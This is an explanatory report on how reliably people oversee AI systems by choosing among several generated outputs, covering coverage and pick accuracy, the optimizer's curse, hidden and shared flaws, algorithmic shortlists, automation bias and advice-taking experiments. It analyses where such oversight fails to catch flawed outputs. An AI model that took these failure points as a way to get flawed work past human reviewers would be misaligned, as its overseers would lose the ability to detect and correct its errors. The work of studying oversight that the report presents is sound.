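# How reliably people oversee AI by choosing among its outputs

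## What it means to oversee an AI by picking from its outputs

Human oversight of AI means monitoring an automated system, checking its results, and stepping in or overruling it when something goes wrong, so that its behaviour stays acceptable. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) defines the term similarly, and notes that under the European Union's AI Act, overseers should be able to disregard an output altogether. One easy way to give a person some control is to have the AI system produce several answers to the same request and let the person choose. Language models suit this method because they generate each answer partly at random and so rarely produce the same one twice. In this report, each answer is a candidate, and choosing one is selection, whether or not the person may also refuse them all.

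Suppose a programmer asks a coding tool for a function that averages a list of customer ratings, and the tool returns four versions. All four give the right average for an ordinary list. Three first check whether the list is empty and, if it is, return a marker meaning "no ratings yet". The fourth just adds up the ratings and divides by how many there are, so an empty list makes it divide by zero and crash the program. Leaving out the check also makes this version the shortest and easiest to read, so a programmer who compares the four by eye may well like it best. Its error is a subtle flaw, which means that it doesn't show in the candidate's appearance and takes checking or expertise to find. Here, running the function once with an empty list would expose the flaw.

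### Approving, editing and answering first

If the tool had returned only the short version, the programmer would have had to decide whether it was good enough to use. With four versions, the programmer can answer the easier question of which is best without asking whether any of them is good enough. Comparison does help in one way, because three versions contain a check that the short one lacks, and a single output could not have given the programmer that hint. But comparing the versions does not expose a shared flaw, such as all four counting an unanswered survey question as zero stars.

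Even real differences are easy to miss. Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, interviewed people who routinely read many outputs for one prompt, and warned that important differences can be hard to see "within a wall of similar text". They also noted that some users want to assemble their own answer from the best parts of several outputs instead of picking one.

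Editing gives a person more control than selection does. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a study of novice software engineering students working with generative AI, found that the students changed the generated code themselves, rewrote their prompts, asked the AI for clarification, or threw the output away. A person who only selects gets the chosen output exactly as the AI wrote it, including any flaws.

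In a stricter arrangement, the person answers first. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document-review tool that makes reviewers finish their own evaluation before they see the AI's, then shows the two side by side. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising earlier research on people, reports that they are less likely to over-rely on an AI's recommendation if they decide before seeing it. Answering first gives the reviewer an independent standard for judging the AI's output, but the reviewer has to do the whole job, so the AI saves little labour.

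People overseeing an AI sometimes do the task themselves and compare answers without being told to. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports workshops in which domain experts assigned to oversee an AI exam grader mostly graded the tests themselves and compared their marks with the AI's. People who only choose among an AI's outputs skip that work, so they have no independent answer to compare the outputs against.

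### Where people select

People often choose among an AI's outputs, though few of them would call it oversight. Developers of language models ask people to judge which of two or more outputs is better, then use these preference ratings to train the models. Companies also ask ordinary users of chat products to make similar choices. According to Google's *feedback policies*, its AI Studio occasionally shows two responses to one prompt side by side and asks which the user prefers.

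Some programming tools let users choose among several AI outputs. OpenAI's *Command line options* lists a setting that makes its coding agent, Codex, attempt a task up to four times. The editor Cursor can run the same prompt on several models at once, each in its own copy of the code. A reply in the forum thread *What's the point of multiple agents?* explains that the user then compares the results and applies the preferred one. Cursor's *2.0 · Changelog* also describes generating several plans for the user to review before any agent starts work. In version 2.2, Cursor began evaluating the finished runs and recommending one, with a comment giving the reasons. One user in the same thread complained that comparing runs is difficult for a human reviewer, so the recommendation is presumably welcome, but it also means that the programmer now compares the runs knowing which one the tool recommends.

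In medicine, the candidates are often possible diagnoses. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians could see an AI's ranked list. They chose a diagnosis from the list in 84.2% of visits and the top-ranked one in 60.9%, so when they chose from the list, they took its first entry about 72% of the time. The review treats these figures as agreement rather than accuracy, because the clinicians had seen the list before they decided and there was no independent record of the true diagnosis. The figures therefore can't show whether clinicians agreed with the list because it was good or because it was persuasive.

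### Three tasks, and how to count success

Overseeing by selection involves three tasks, and a person can be good at one and poor at another. The first is to pick the best candidate. In the example, the programmer does this by comparing the three sound versions of the averaging function on speed, clarity and fit with the rest of the program, which programmers tend to be competent at. The second is to notice a flaw in a candidate that looks good, which in the example requires realizing that the list might be empty. The third is to reject all the candidates when they are all bad, as the programmer should if all four versions count missing answers as zero stars.

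Two quantities describe how often selection ends well. Coverage is how often the set of candidates contains at least one acceptable answer. Pick accuracy is how often the person chooses an acceptable candidate when the set contains one. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew the same distinction for automated selection, under the names coverage and precision, and stressed that a system needs both. Multiplying the two gives the overall rate of success:

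success = coverage × pick accuracy

With coverage of 0.9 and pick accuracy of 0.8, the result is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Out of 100 requests, 90 produce at least one acceptable candidate. The programmer picks an acceptable one in 72 of those, and in the other 18 picks a bad candidate or rejects them all. The remaining 10 requests produce no acceptable candidate.

How much of the 72% is the programmer's doing? Suppose each attempt by the AI is acceptable with probability 0.44, independently of the rest. Four attempts then contain at least one acceptable answer with probability 1 − 0.56⁴, which is about 0.90. Somebody choosing blindfolded would get an acceptable answer 44% of the time, and that corresponds to a pick accuracy of 0.44 / 0.90, or about 0.49. Judgement has raised pick accuracy from 0.49 to 0.80, a much more modest achievement than "80% accurate" suggests on its own. (Real attempts by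 one model are not independent. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that for a given rate of success per attempt, correlation lowers coverage below what this formula predicts.)

Automatic selectors can fail to pick out the correct answers that extra attempts produce, so coverage can rise while pick accuracy falls. Brown and colleagues had a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, attempt competition-style mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the share of problems on which an automatic method returned the right answer rose from 40.50% to 41.41% at best. Pick accuracy, which is that share divided by coverage, fell from about 0.49 to 0.42.

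Selection can also fail when the selector is accurate but the model rarely produces a correct output. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter coding model, given 50 attempts per problem, produced at least one correct program for 37.1% of the problems in the LiveCodeBench benchmark. Using the benchmark's public tests to choose among the attempts yielded a correct program for 33.7%. That is a pick accuracy of about 0.91, yet two thirds of the problems went unsolved. A perfect selector would have gained only 3.4 percentage points. No human judge took part in either experiment, but the same limit applies to people, who cannot pick a correct answer if the model hasn't produced one.

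When no output is acceptable, a careful chooser can reject the whole set, but the score from multiplying coverage by pick accuracy doesn't reflect this. For the 10 requests out of 100 that yielded nothing acceptable, a programmer who rejects every set loses some time, while one who always picks something adds 10 faulty functions to the software. Both score 0.72 overall. Refusal therefore needs a separate measure, the share of sets with no acceptable output that the person rejects.

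Raters can reject every output only if the interface lets them. Lambert (2023), in *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, gave raters a slider from 1 to 8 and told them to mark a tie as 4 or 5, so two terrible answers could receive the same mark as two excellent ones. A ChatGPT user complained in a forum post entitled *Stupid Feature* that both answers were often wrong, yet the product still asked for a favourite. Some later rating schemes let raters reject both answers. The instructions for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of ratings, include the option "Neither response is valid" but reserve it for pairs too bad to be worth comparing, so raters must still choose between two flawed but usable answers.

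### Relying too much and too little

A person working with an AI can over-rely on it, by following a wrong answer, or under-rely on it, by rejecting a right one. In selection, a programmer over-relies by taking the crashing version because the tool recommended it, and under-relies by discarding all four versions and spending the afternoon writing a fifth that is no better. Both need to be measured together, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) therefore propose scoring checking tasks with signal detection theory, which measures the ability to tell good from bad separately from a general readiness to object.

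Automation bias is one source of overreliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on bad advice, as when the programmer accepts the tool's recommended version despite a failed test. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the programmer never tries an empty list because the tool's comments do not mention one.

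How often AI suggestions mislead experts depends a good deal on how one counts. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but it also led them to abandon a correct judgement for a wrong one at a rate of about 7%. An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, produced much worse figures. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI suggested the right category, but only 45.5% when it suggested a wrong one. The suggestions were simulated, and after 10 correct ones, 12 of the next 40 were wrong, so the results are weak evidence of how often a real product would mislead anybody. They do show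 that expertise reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

Anchoring is the tendency for the first value or option a person sees to influence their final judgement. Even an arbitrary number can have this effect, so it doesn't depend on trust in machines. When people choose among an AI's outputs, the order of the outputs may therefore matter as well as their content. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues showed people an AI's two most likely answers and observed that participants stuck with the first and gave the second too little weight, even when the second was correct. This observation comes from a qualitative analysis, which didn't measure the size of the effect. The clinicians who so often chose the top diagnosis on the list may have agreed with the AI's ranking, but the observation suggests they may instead have stopped looking after they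 read the first line.

### Why a preference is not yet oversight

Lambert's instructions told raters that "helpful" meant whatever answer they personally found more useful. By that definition, a sincere rater cannot be wrong. The programmer who prefers the short averaging function has reported that preference truthfully, even though the program will crash on the first product without reviews. Oversight requires judging outputs by a standard other than the rater's taste, such as whether the code runs, whether the diagnosis is right, or whether a plan would harm someone who isn't present. A preference also only ranks one output above another, without establishing whether either is fit to use.

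Organisations can mistake a record of selection for evidence that the selected output is correct. A log entry showing that a named person chose version four establishes who had the authority to decide. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) states, in a discussion of safety-critical work, that recorded acceptance does not by itself establish that the accepted output is correct. Judging that requires knowing what the person checked and whether the check could have found a fault.

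A person can check the averaging function in a few seconds by running it on an empty list. Other outputs have no such quick test, and *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) argues that people find it harder to verify AI outputs as AI systems take on more complex tasks. Someone choosing among four long research summaries has to either read the sources or judge the summaries by how they look.

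## What theory says selection can and cannot achieve

When a person chooses among AI outputs by how good they seem, the result depends on how closely apparent quality matches actual quality. Simple probability models quantify this by treating the person as a noisy measuring instrument. They predict the results of selection under stated conditions, but only experiments can show whether people meet those conditions.

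### How much choosing adds

Suppose that the candidates for one request vary in true quality and that a person forms an impression of each. Assume that quality and impression, each measured in standard deviations from its average, follow a joint normal distribution (a two-variable bell curve) with correlation r. The impressions rank the candidates perfectly at r = 1 and no better than chance at r = 0. Between two candidates, the person picks the better one about 60% of the time at r = 0.3 and about 80% of the time at r = 0.8.

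A candidate that makes an impression of p has an expected true quality of r × p, because only part of a good impression reflects real merit. The person picks the candidate with the highest impression. On average, that impression equals the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard normal distribution, written here as m(n). It follows that

expected true quality of the pick = r × m(n)

The table gives the result in standard deviations above the AI's average answer.

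| Candidates (n) | m(n) | Gain at r = 0.3 | Gain at r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.53 | 1.41 |

A candidate 0.82 standard deviations above average is better than about 79% of the answers the AI would give to that request, and one at 0.31 is better than about 62%. Each extra candidate adds less than the one before. The third and fourth together raise m(n) by 0.47, while the next twelve raise it by only 0.74. The gain is also proportional to r, the measure of the person's judgement, so someone with r = 0.3 would need to read ten candidates to match what someone with r = 0.8 gets from two.

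The standard deviation and the correlation in the formula both refer to the candidates for a single request. If three quarters of the variance in quality comes from differences in difficulty between requests, the standard deviation among candidates for one request is half the overall figure, and the gain is half what the overall figure would suggest. A correlation calculated across requests can also mislead. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed automatic methods for selecting among AI answers, including a language model that scored proposed fixes for software bugs. A good fix outscored a bad one 79% of the time across all bugs, and 75% of the time among fixes for the same bug. Part of the scorer's apparent skill was in telling easy bugs from hard ones, which doesn't help in choosing among fixes for the same bug.

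### Why the chosen candidate disappoints

The output a person picks is better than average, but it tends to be worse than it looked. The person's impression of each output is its true quality plus an error, and the output that looks best probably has a favourable error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. If three options are equally good and each is estimated with an error whose standard deviation is 1, the option with the highest estimate will on average look 0.85 better than it is.

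The expected disappointment is greatest when the options hardly differ in true value, which is probably common among several answers from one model. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports an expected disappointment of 0.54 when the true values lie one unit apart and 0.07 when they lie three units apart. The person picks the best option 73% of the time in the first case and 98% in the second. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in the simulation.

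When a score equals true quality plus independent noise, only part of an apparent advantage is real. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the real share as the variance of true quality divided by the variance of quality and noise together. In the notation above, that share is r², or 9% at r = 0.3 and 64% at r = 0.8. If a person with r = 0.3 chooses from four candidates, the chosen one appears to be 3.4 standard deviations of true quality above average but is actually 0.3 above.

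*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, stresses that the optimizer may still be deciding well and that the error is in the estimate of the decision's value. Its author also agrees with a reader that the winner's curse has a similar structure. The lowest bidder for a contract has often underestimated the cost, and then loses money on it.

The standard remedy is to adjust each impression towards the average, and to adjust noisier impressions more. If every impression is equally noisy, this lowers expectations without changing the ranking, but the ranking can change if some candidates are harder to judge than others. Suppose one research summary looks 2 units better than average but cites sources the reader doesn't know, so only a quarter of its apparent advantage is likely to be real. Another looks 1 unit better than average and cites sources the reader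 knows, so three quarters of its apparent advantage is likely to be real. The expected advantages are 0.5 and 0.75 units, so the second summary is the better choice even though it looks less impressive.

The curse matters most when a person must decide whether to reject even the best candidate. Someone who picks the most impressive candidate and then uses the same impression to judge whether it is good enough will accept too often, because that impression tends to overstate its quality, and by more as the number of candidates grows. A fresh check whose errors are independent of the first impression, such as running the code, avoids this.

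### Flaws that escape notice

A scale of quality doesn't capture well whether a candidate contains a serious flaw, which is often what matters. Suppose that each candidate has a flaw with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The person notices half of all flaws, never objects to a sound candidate, and picks at random among those that look sound. On average, 80 out of 100 candidates are sound and 20 are flawed. The person notices 10 of the flawed ones, which leaves 90 candidates that look sound. Of these, 10 are flawed, so the person's pick is flawed with probability 10/90, or about 0.11.

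If the person has to pick something, there is one further way to go wrong. With probability 0.1ⁿ, the person notices a flaw in every one of the n candidates and has to take a bad one anyway. The overall risk is

risk of a flawed pick = 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.1ⁿ

This is 0.20 with one candidate, 0.12 with two and about 0.11 with four. It never falls below 0.11, because the person can't see the remaining flaws no matter how many candidates there are.

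If the person may refuse every candidate, the flawed share of accepted candidates is 0.11 for any n, including n = 1. Extra candidates only raise the yield, the share of requests that end with an accepted candidate, from 90% with one candidate to 99% with two and 99.99% with four. In the forced choice, the second candidate helped only because it gave the person an alternative when the first looked bad.

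Iyengar proves a general version of this result for any selector that accepts or rejects candidates one at a time and then submits an accepted one at random. If a is the probability that a candidate is both correct and accepted, and s the probability that it is accepted, then n candidates yield a correct submission with probability

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

In the example, a is 0.8 and s is 0.9, so the probability rises towards a ceiling of 0.89.

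Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found such a ceiling in an earlier study of code, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models write short programs until one passed a benchmark's standard tests, then ran the passing programs through a much larger set. Some failed, including one that could not handle an empty list. Even with unlimited attempts, many weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, because too many of the programs that passed the standard tests were wrong. In mathematics, *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic marking with manual checking and found that the gap between their results persisted as the number of samples grew.

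The constant 0.11 is too optimistic in one respect, because it assumes all requests are equally hard. Stroebl and colleagues found that the share of false passes rose with the number of attempts. The models solved easy tasks within a few tries, so the later attempts went to hard tasks, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong. If a hidden bug did four times as much harm as a correct program did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison, and it fell to zero when the harm was high enough.

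People may not keep noticing half of all flaws as models improve. In Iyengar's analysis of 17 code-writing models, the share of wrong programs that passed the standard tests rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Human reviewers may not show the same pattern. But if a new model halved the flaw rate from 0.2 to 0.1 and people noticed none of the remaining flaws, the flawed share of accepted work would be 0.10, barely lower than before.

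### When every candidate has the same flaw

So far the flaws have been independent. Suppose instead that the AI misunderstands 20% of requests in a way that affects every candidate, such as by counting unanswered survey questions as zero stars. A person who must pick one then ends up with a flawed candidate 20% of the time, however many candidates there are.

When a reviewer can refuse all the candidates, the effect of adding more depends on how the reviewer spots flaws. Suppose one reviewer has a separate 50% chance of spotting the flaw in each copy and rejects only the copies where they spot it. Extra candidates then make the result worse because they give the reviewer more chances to miss the flaw. The flawed share of accepted work rises from 0.11 with one candidate to 0.16 with two and 0.19 with four. A second reviewer, after spotting the flaw once, checks the other copies and finds it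 there too, so the share falls to 0.06 with two candidates and below 0.02 with four. A third reviewer either knows the rule about unanswered questions or doesn't, so they catch the flaw in every copy or in none, and the share stays at 0.11.

Automatic judges often make the same mistakes as one another. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, each with verdicts from eight language models. For a third of the answers, at least six of the models gave the wrong verdict. As a result, taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of relying on one made almost no difference to how often the system submitted a correct answer. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and using nine verdicts raised that rate by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points. A second human reviewer would presumably also help only if the two people miss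 different things.

### When comparison helps and when it misleads

The hidden-flaw calculation assumes that people examine each candidate separately. But comparing candidates can help people notice flaws. For example, a programmer who sees three functions check for an empty list may well ask why the fourth doesn't. Suppose a sound candidate in the set raises the chance of noticing each flaw from 0.5 to 0.9. The risk in a forced choice is then 0.06 instead of 0.12 with two candidates, and 0.03 with four. As more candidates are added, the risk levels off again at about 0.02, because the person still misses one flaw in ten.

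The calculation also assumes that unnoticed flaws don't affect how attractive a candidate is. The short averaging function shows how this can fail, since it looks clean because it leaves out the check. In the extreme case, the person picks a candidate with an unnoticed flaw whenever the set contains one. Extra candidates then make it more likely that the set contains one, and the risk rises from 0.20 with one or two candidates to 0.34 with four and 0.81 with sixteen.

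| Risk of a flawed pick when the person must choose | 1 candidate | 2 candidates | 4 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent flaws, random pick among those that look sound | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Same flaw in every candidate | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Sound candidates help expose flawed ones | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Unnoticed flawed candidates look best | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

The first formula can't describe the last row, because the relation between looks and quality changes direction there. Candidates with flaws the person notices rank lowest, sound ones rank in the middle, and those with flaws the person misses rank highest. With two candidates these effects cancel out, so the risk stays at 0.20. With more, the person increasingly picks from the top group, where every candidate is flawed.

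Which row is closest to reality depends on the task and the model. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs with hidden bugs were also less readable than correct ones, for example because they broke naming conventions more often, so a reviewer who preferred tidy code would have done somewhat better than chance. Iyengar reports that an automatic selector that submits the highest-scoring answer did better than random choice on one benchmark and worse on another. On MATH-500 it was right 86% to 93% of the time, against about 81% for picking at random among the answers that judges accepted. On GPQA it was right about 43% of the time, against 46% to 49% for picking at random among answers that a single judge accepted. As the number of candidates grows, such a selector's accuracy approaches the share of correct answers among those with the very highest scores, which can be lower than the share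 among all acceptable-looking answers. Developers who train models to win comparisons may make this more likely.

### A shortlist from an algorithm

In all these calculations, the AI only supplies candidates and the person judges them. Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (*When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, 2023) study an algorithm that also judges. It ranks n items and shows the top k to a person, who chooses one. Their example is a doctor choosing a diagnostic label from a shortlist. They ask whether the person and algorithm together pick the single best item more often than either would alone.

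They describe both parties' errors with the Mallows model, a standard way to represent imperfect rankings. It starts from the true order and counts inversions, meaning pairs of items that a ranking puts the wrong way round. A ranking with d inversions has a probability proportional to

exp(−φ × d)

where φ measures accuracy. At φ = 0 all orders would be equally likely, and as φ grows the true order becomes more and more probable. With three items and φ = 1, a party puts the best item first 66.5% of the time.

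The main theorem covers the case where the algorithm shortlists two items and the person chooses one. If the person and the algorithm are equally accurate and err independently, together they pick the best item more often than either does alone. For three items and φ = 1, the formula gives a 69.3% chance of picking the best item, just under three percentage points higher than either has alone. The pair can succeed where the algorithm alone would fail if the algorithm ranks the best item second. The person may rank that item first, or may prefer a wrong item that the algorithm left off the shortlist and so choose the best item from the two that remain.

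Donahue and colleagues prove the theorem by matching each case where the person rescues the algorithm with one where the person spoils its correct choice. They take a rescue and, in both parties' rankings, swap the best item with the one the algorithm had put first. On a shortlist of two, these items are next to each other in the algorithm's ranking, so the swap removes exactly one inversion and makes that ranking more probable by a factor of exp(φ). The swap adds at least one inversion to the person's ranking, which makes it less probable by at least the same factor. So no spoiled choice is more probable than its paired rescue, and some are strictly less probable. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to shortlists of any length between one and the full set, but it compares the person and algorithm together only with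 the person alone.

When the person and the algorithm differ in accuracy, the benefit of pairing them depends on which is more accurate. With three items and a shortlist of two, a person with φ = 1 still gains from an algorithm with a φ of only 0.77. If the algorithm is more accurate, the pair outperforms it only when its lead is tiny. With φ = 2 for the algorithm and φ = 1 for the person, the algorithm alone picks the best item 86.7% of the time, the person alone 66.5%, and the pair 73.3%. The shortlist helps the person, but letting the person choose lowers accuracy by more than 13 points compared with taking the algorithm's first choice. Past a certain point, a better algorithm adds little to the pair's accuracy, because the best item is already on nearly every shortlist and most of the remaining errors come from the person's final choice.

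Song and colleagues find that the most helpful algorithm makes different mistakes from the person using it. Suppose Alice mistakes the second-best of three routes for the best 10% of the time but never chooses the worst. A map application that shows her only the best and worst routes lets her choose correctly every time, whereas one that shows the best two leaves her error rate at 10%. If only the best item has any value, the ideal algorithm ranks it first and the others from worst to best. When an algorithm ranks a bad item first, surrounding it with worse alternatives likewise makes the person more likely to choose it, so whoever assembles the shortlist has considerable influence over a choice that is formally the person's.

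### What anchoring does to the shortlist

The theorem requires the person to form a ranking independently of the algorithm. Donahue and colleagues also model a person who anchors on the algorithm's order. They replace the count of inversions with a weighted average of the ranking's distance from the true order and its distance from the algorithm's order. If the weight w on the second distance is 0, the person ranks independently, and if it is 1, the person treats the algorithm's order as the truth and deviates from it only at random.

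With full anchoring (w = 1), the pair always do worse than the algorithm alone if the shortlist has more than one item, however accurate either party is, because the person adds noise but no information. For three items, a shortlist of two and φ = 1 for both, the pair's success rate falls from 69.3% to 55.2%. At w = 0.5 it is 62.4%, which is below the 66.5% that either would achieve alone. In simulations with five items, partial anchoring left room for a gain only when the anchoring was weak or the shortlist was short. With strong anchoring, it could be best to show a single item, which leaves the person no choice to make.

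This model of anchoring assumes that even a fully anchored person chooses partly at random, which is the only reason they do worse than the algorithm. A person who always took the first item on the list would do exactly as well as the algorithm. Neither person corrects the algorithm's mistakes. Real people may choose less randomly than the model assumes, and experiments that change the order of the options measure how strongly position affects their choices.

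### Samples from a single model

A coding tool that returns four attempts doesn't fit this model well. The algorithm in the theorem helps by discarding items it rates as worse, but the tool returns all four of the language model's samples, so programmers have only their own judgment to rely on. A tool can add a second assessment by recommending an attempt, as Cursor does, but this risks anchoring the programmer.

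The theorem also assumes that a best item exists and that the person must choose something, so it doesn't cover a programmer who is shown four bad functions and rightly rejects them all. In the Mallows model, the most probable ranking is always the true one, so a party can make random errors but can't be biased, as an algorithm would be if it tended to put a wrong item first. Donahue and colleagues leave biased parties to future work.

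The hardest assumption to defend is that errors are independent, both between the person and the AI and from one attempt to the next. Iyengar measured independence between attempts using stored answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model that Brown and colleagues ran thousands of times on mathematics problems. The model solved the average problem on 27% of attempts. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The measured figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding candidates from a second model, Google's Gemma-7B, raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer by only 1.6 percentage points, because it struggled with mostly the same problems. The gain would have been about 5 points if the two models' failures had been independent.

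## Experiments on how people weigh advice

Psychologists have studied for decades how people combine their own judgement with someone else's. Most of their experiments ask for numerical answers instead of drafts or plans, so that researchers can measure exactly how far a person moves towards an adviser's answer. In nearly all the experiments, people already have an answer when they receive the advice. Someone choosing among an AI's outputs often has no answer of their own, so the results only partly apply to that choice.

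### First estimate, advice, final estimate

The standard experiment, known as the judge-adviser system, goes back to *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995). A participant, the judge, first estimates an unknown quantity, such as the distance between two cities. The judge then sees an estimate from an adviser, who may be an expert, an earlier participant or an algorithm, and gives a second estimate, which may be the same as the first.

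The usual measure of the adviser's influence is the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the judge moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the first estimate is 100, the advice is 140 and the final estimate is 115, the judge has moved 15 of the 40 units toward the advice, so the weight is 15/40 = 0.375. The weight is 0 if the judge ignores the advice and 1 if the judge adopts it completely.

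The formula handles some reactions badly. A judge who moves away from the advice, from 100 to 92, has a weight of −0.2, which researchers typically record as 0. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* that this raises the average slightly. When the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero and researchers drop the case, even though the agreement may have made the judge much more confident. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022) argue more broadly in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* that the focus on single best guesses has given a narrow picture of what it means to heed advice.

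### How far people move

Bailey and colleagues pooled 346 results from 129 independent datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, judges moved 39% of the way to the advice. They moved 32% of the way when the experimenters' description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. The judges' age, gender and culture made no detectable difference, though hardly any participants were children or over 65.

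These averages may be somewhat too high, because the pattern of results suggests that studies finding little influence were less likely to be published. A statistical correction for the missing studies lowers the three figures to 29%, 36% and 41%. The paper's main regression also shows a difference between low and neutral advisers, but its discussion treats the two as equal.

Researchers call the tendency to move less than halfway egocentric discounting. Halfway is the right distance if judge and adviser are equally accurate and make independent errors. If they differ in accuracy, the best weight is different too. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derive it for judges and advisers whose errors are independent and average out to zero:

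best weight of advice = judge's error variance / (judge's error variance + adviser's error variance)

Error variance here is the average squared error. If a judge's error variance is 3 and the adviser's is 1, the judge should move 75% of the way toward the advice. A weight of 0.39 would be ideal if the adviser's error variance were about 1.6 times the judge's. A low weight is therefore a mistake only if the adviser is accurate enough to deserve more. In many of these experiments the advisers were accurate enough, because they were other participants like the judge.

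People also followed advice more on questions without a definite answer. Bailey and colleagues found that, when the adviser was described neutrally, judges moved 35% of the way toward the advice on objective questions, such as the number of coins in a jar, and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as ratings of a service. Much of what people ask AI systems to write also has no definite answer.

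### Why people hold on to their own answer

Anchoring could explain the discounting, with judges starting from their first estimate and adjusting too little. However, *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* (Wang and Du, 2018) cites earlier experiments in which judges discounted advice they received before seeing the question, when they had no first estimate to start from. Insufficient adjustment also fits poorly with the fact that judges often keep their first estimate and sometimes adopt the advice completely.

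A rival account is that judges know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's, so their own looks better supported. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) tested this. Participants estimated life expectancy in eight countries, then saw each of their answers next to one from "another participant" and could revise it. For two countries, the researchers had switched the answers. The "advice" was the participant's own original answer for that country, and the answer shown as their own was the one they had given for the other country. If reasons drove the weighting, participants should have moved most of the way to the "advice", since they had once had reasons for that answer. Those who didn't notice the switch moved only 26% of the way.

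People might still have made up new reasons for whatever answer appeared under their name. But when Trouche and colleagues told another group to respond as quickly as possible, the group moved just 22% of the way, so the preference doesn't seem to need much thinking time. The researchers propose that people have evolved to be wary by default of what others tell them, since others' interests may differ from their own. The results are consistent with this proposal but don't test it directly.

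Wang and Du attribute the discounting of advice to people's confidence in themselves combined with distrust of the adviser. Their participants estimated the number of coins in photographs of a glass. Blurring the photographs lowered participants' confidence and raised the weight they gave advice from 0.36 to 0.45. They gave a weight of 0.20 to advice from an adviser described as untrained and 0.51 to advice from one described as trained, but the "expert" advice was also more accurate, so the description may not explain the whole difference. Participants also rated their trust only after giving their final estimates, so some may have reported trust that matched how much they had just used the advice. Wang and Du describe average confidence as very high, but it was 3.43 on a scale from 0 to 6.

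None of these accounts is sufficient on its own. Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, compared the access-to-reasons account with the idea that people overrate their own ability, and found that neither adequately explained why people give their own view extra weight. Trouche and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people discount advice less when advisers can argue for their estimates, which may be the most important finding for AI. A language model can supply an argument with every answer, including the wrong ones, so its users may discount its advice less than people discounted the bare numbers in these experiments.

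### Choosing where averaging would do better

An average weight can hide what people do on each question. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it fully the other 30%. Their mean weight is 0.3, although they never combine the advice with their own estimate. Soll and Larrick found that such all-or-nothing behaviour is common. In four of their experiments, which Bednarik and Schultze summarise, participants chose either their own estimate or the adviser's in nearly 50% of cases and averaged the two in about 20%. In the rest, they weighted the two unequally.

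Choosing between two people's estimates is often a worse strategy than averaging them. Suppose the truth is 100 and the estimates are 90 and 120. The average is 105, which is off by 5, while the better estimate is off by 10 and the worse by 20. The errors partly cancel because one estimate is too low and the other too high, which Larrick and Soll (2006) call bracketing in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*. If the estimates were 110 and 120, the average would be off by 15, the same as the expected error of a random pick. So averaging never has a larger expected error than picking at random, and has a smaller one whenever the estimates bracket the truth. Larrick and Soll found that people commonly and mistakenly believe the average of two people's estimates is no more accurate than the average person.

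A skilled chooser can beat the average, but only under fairly demanding conditions. In Bednarik and Schultze's model, the error variance of the average of two estimates is a quarter of the sum of their error variances. Even someone who always knew which adviser was more accurate would do better by averaging, unless one adviser's error variance was more than three times the other's. Choosing does somewhat better relative to averaging when the advisers share a bias, because averaging can't cancel an error they both make.

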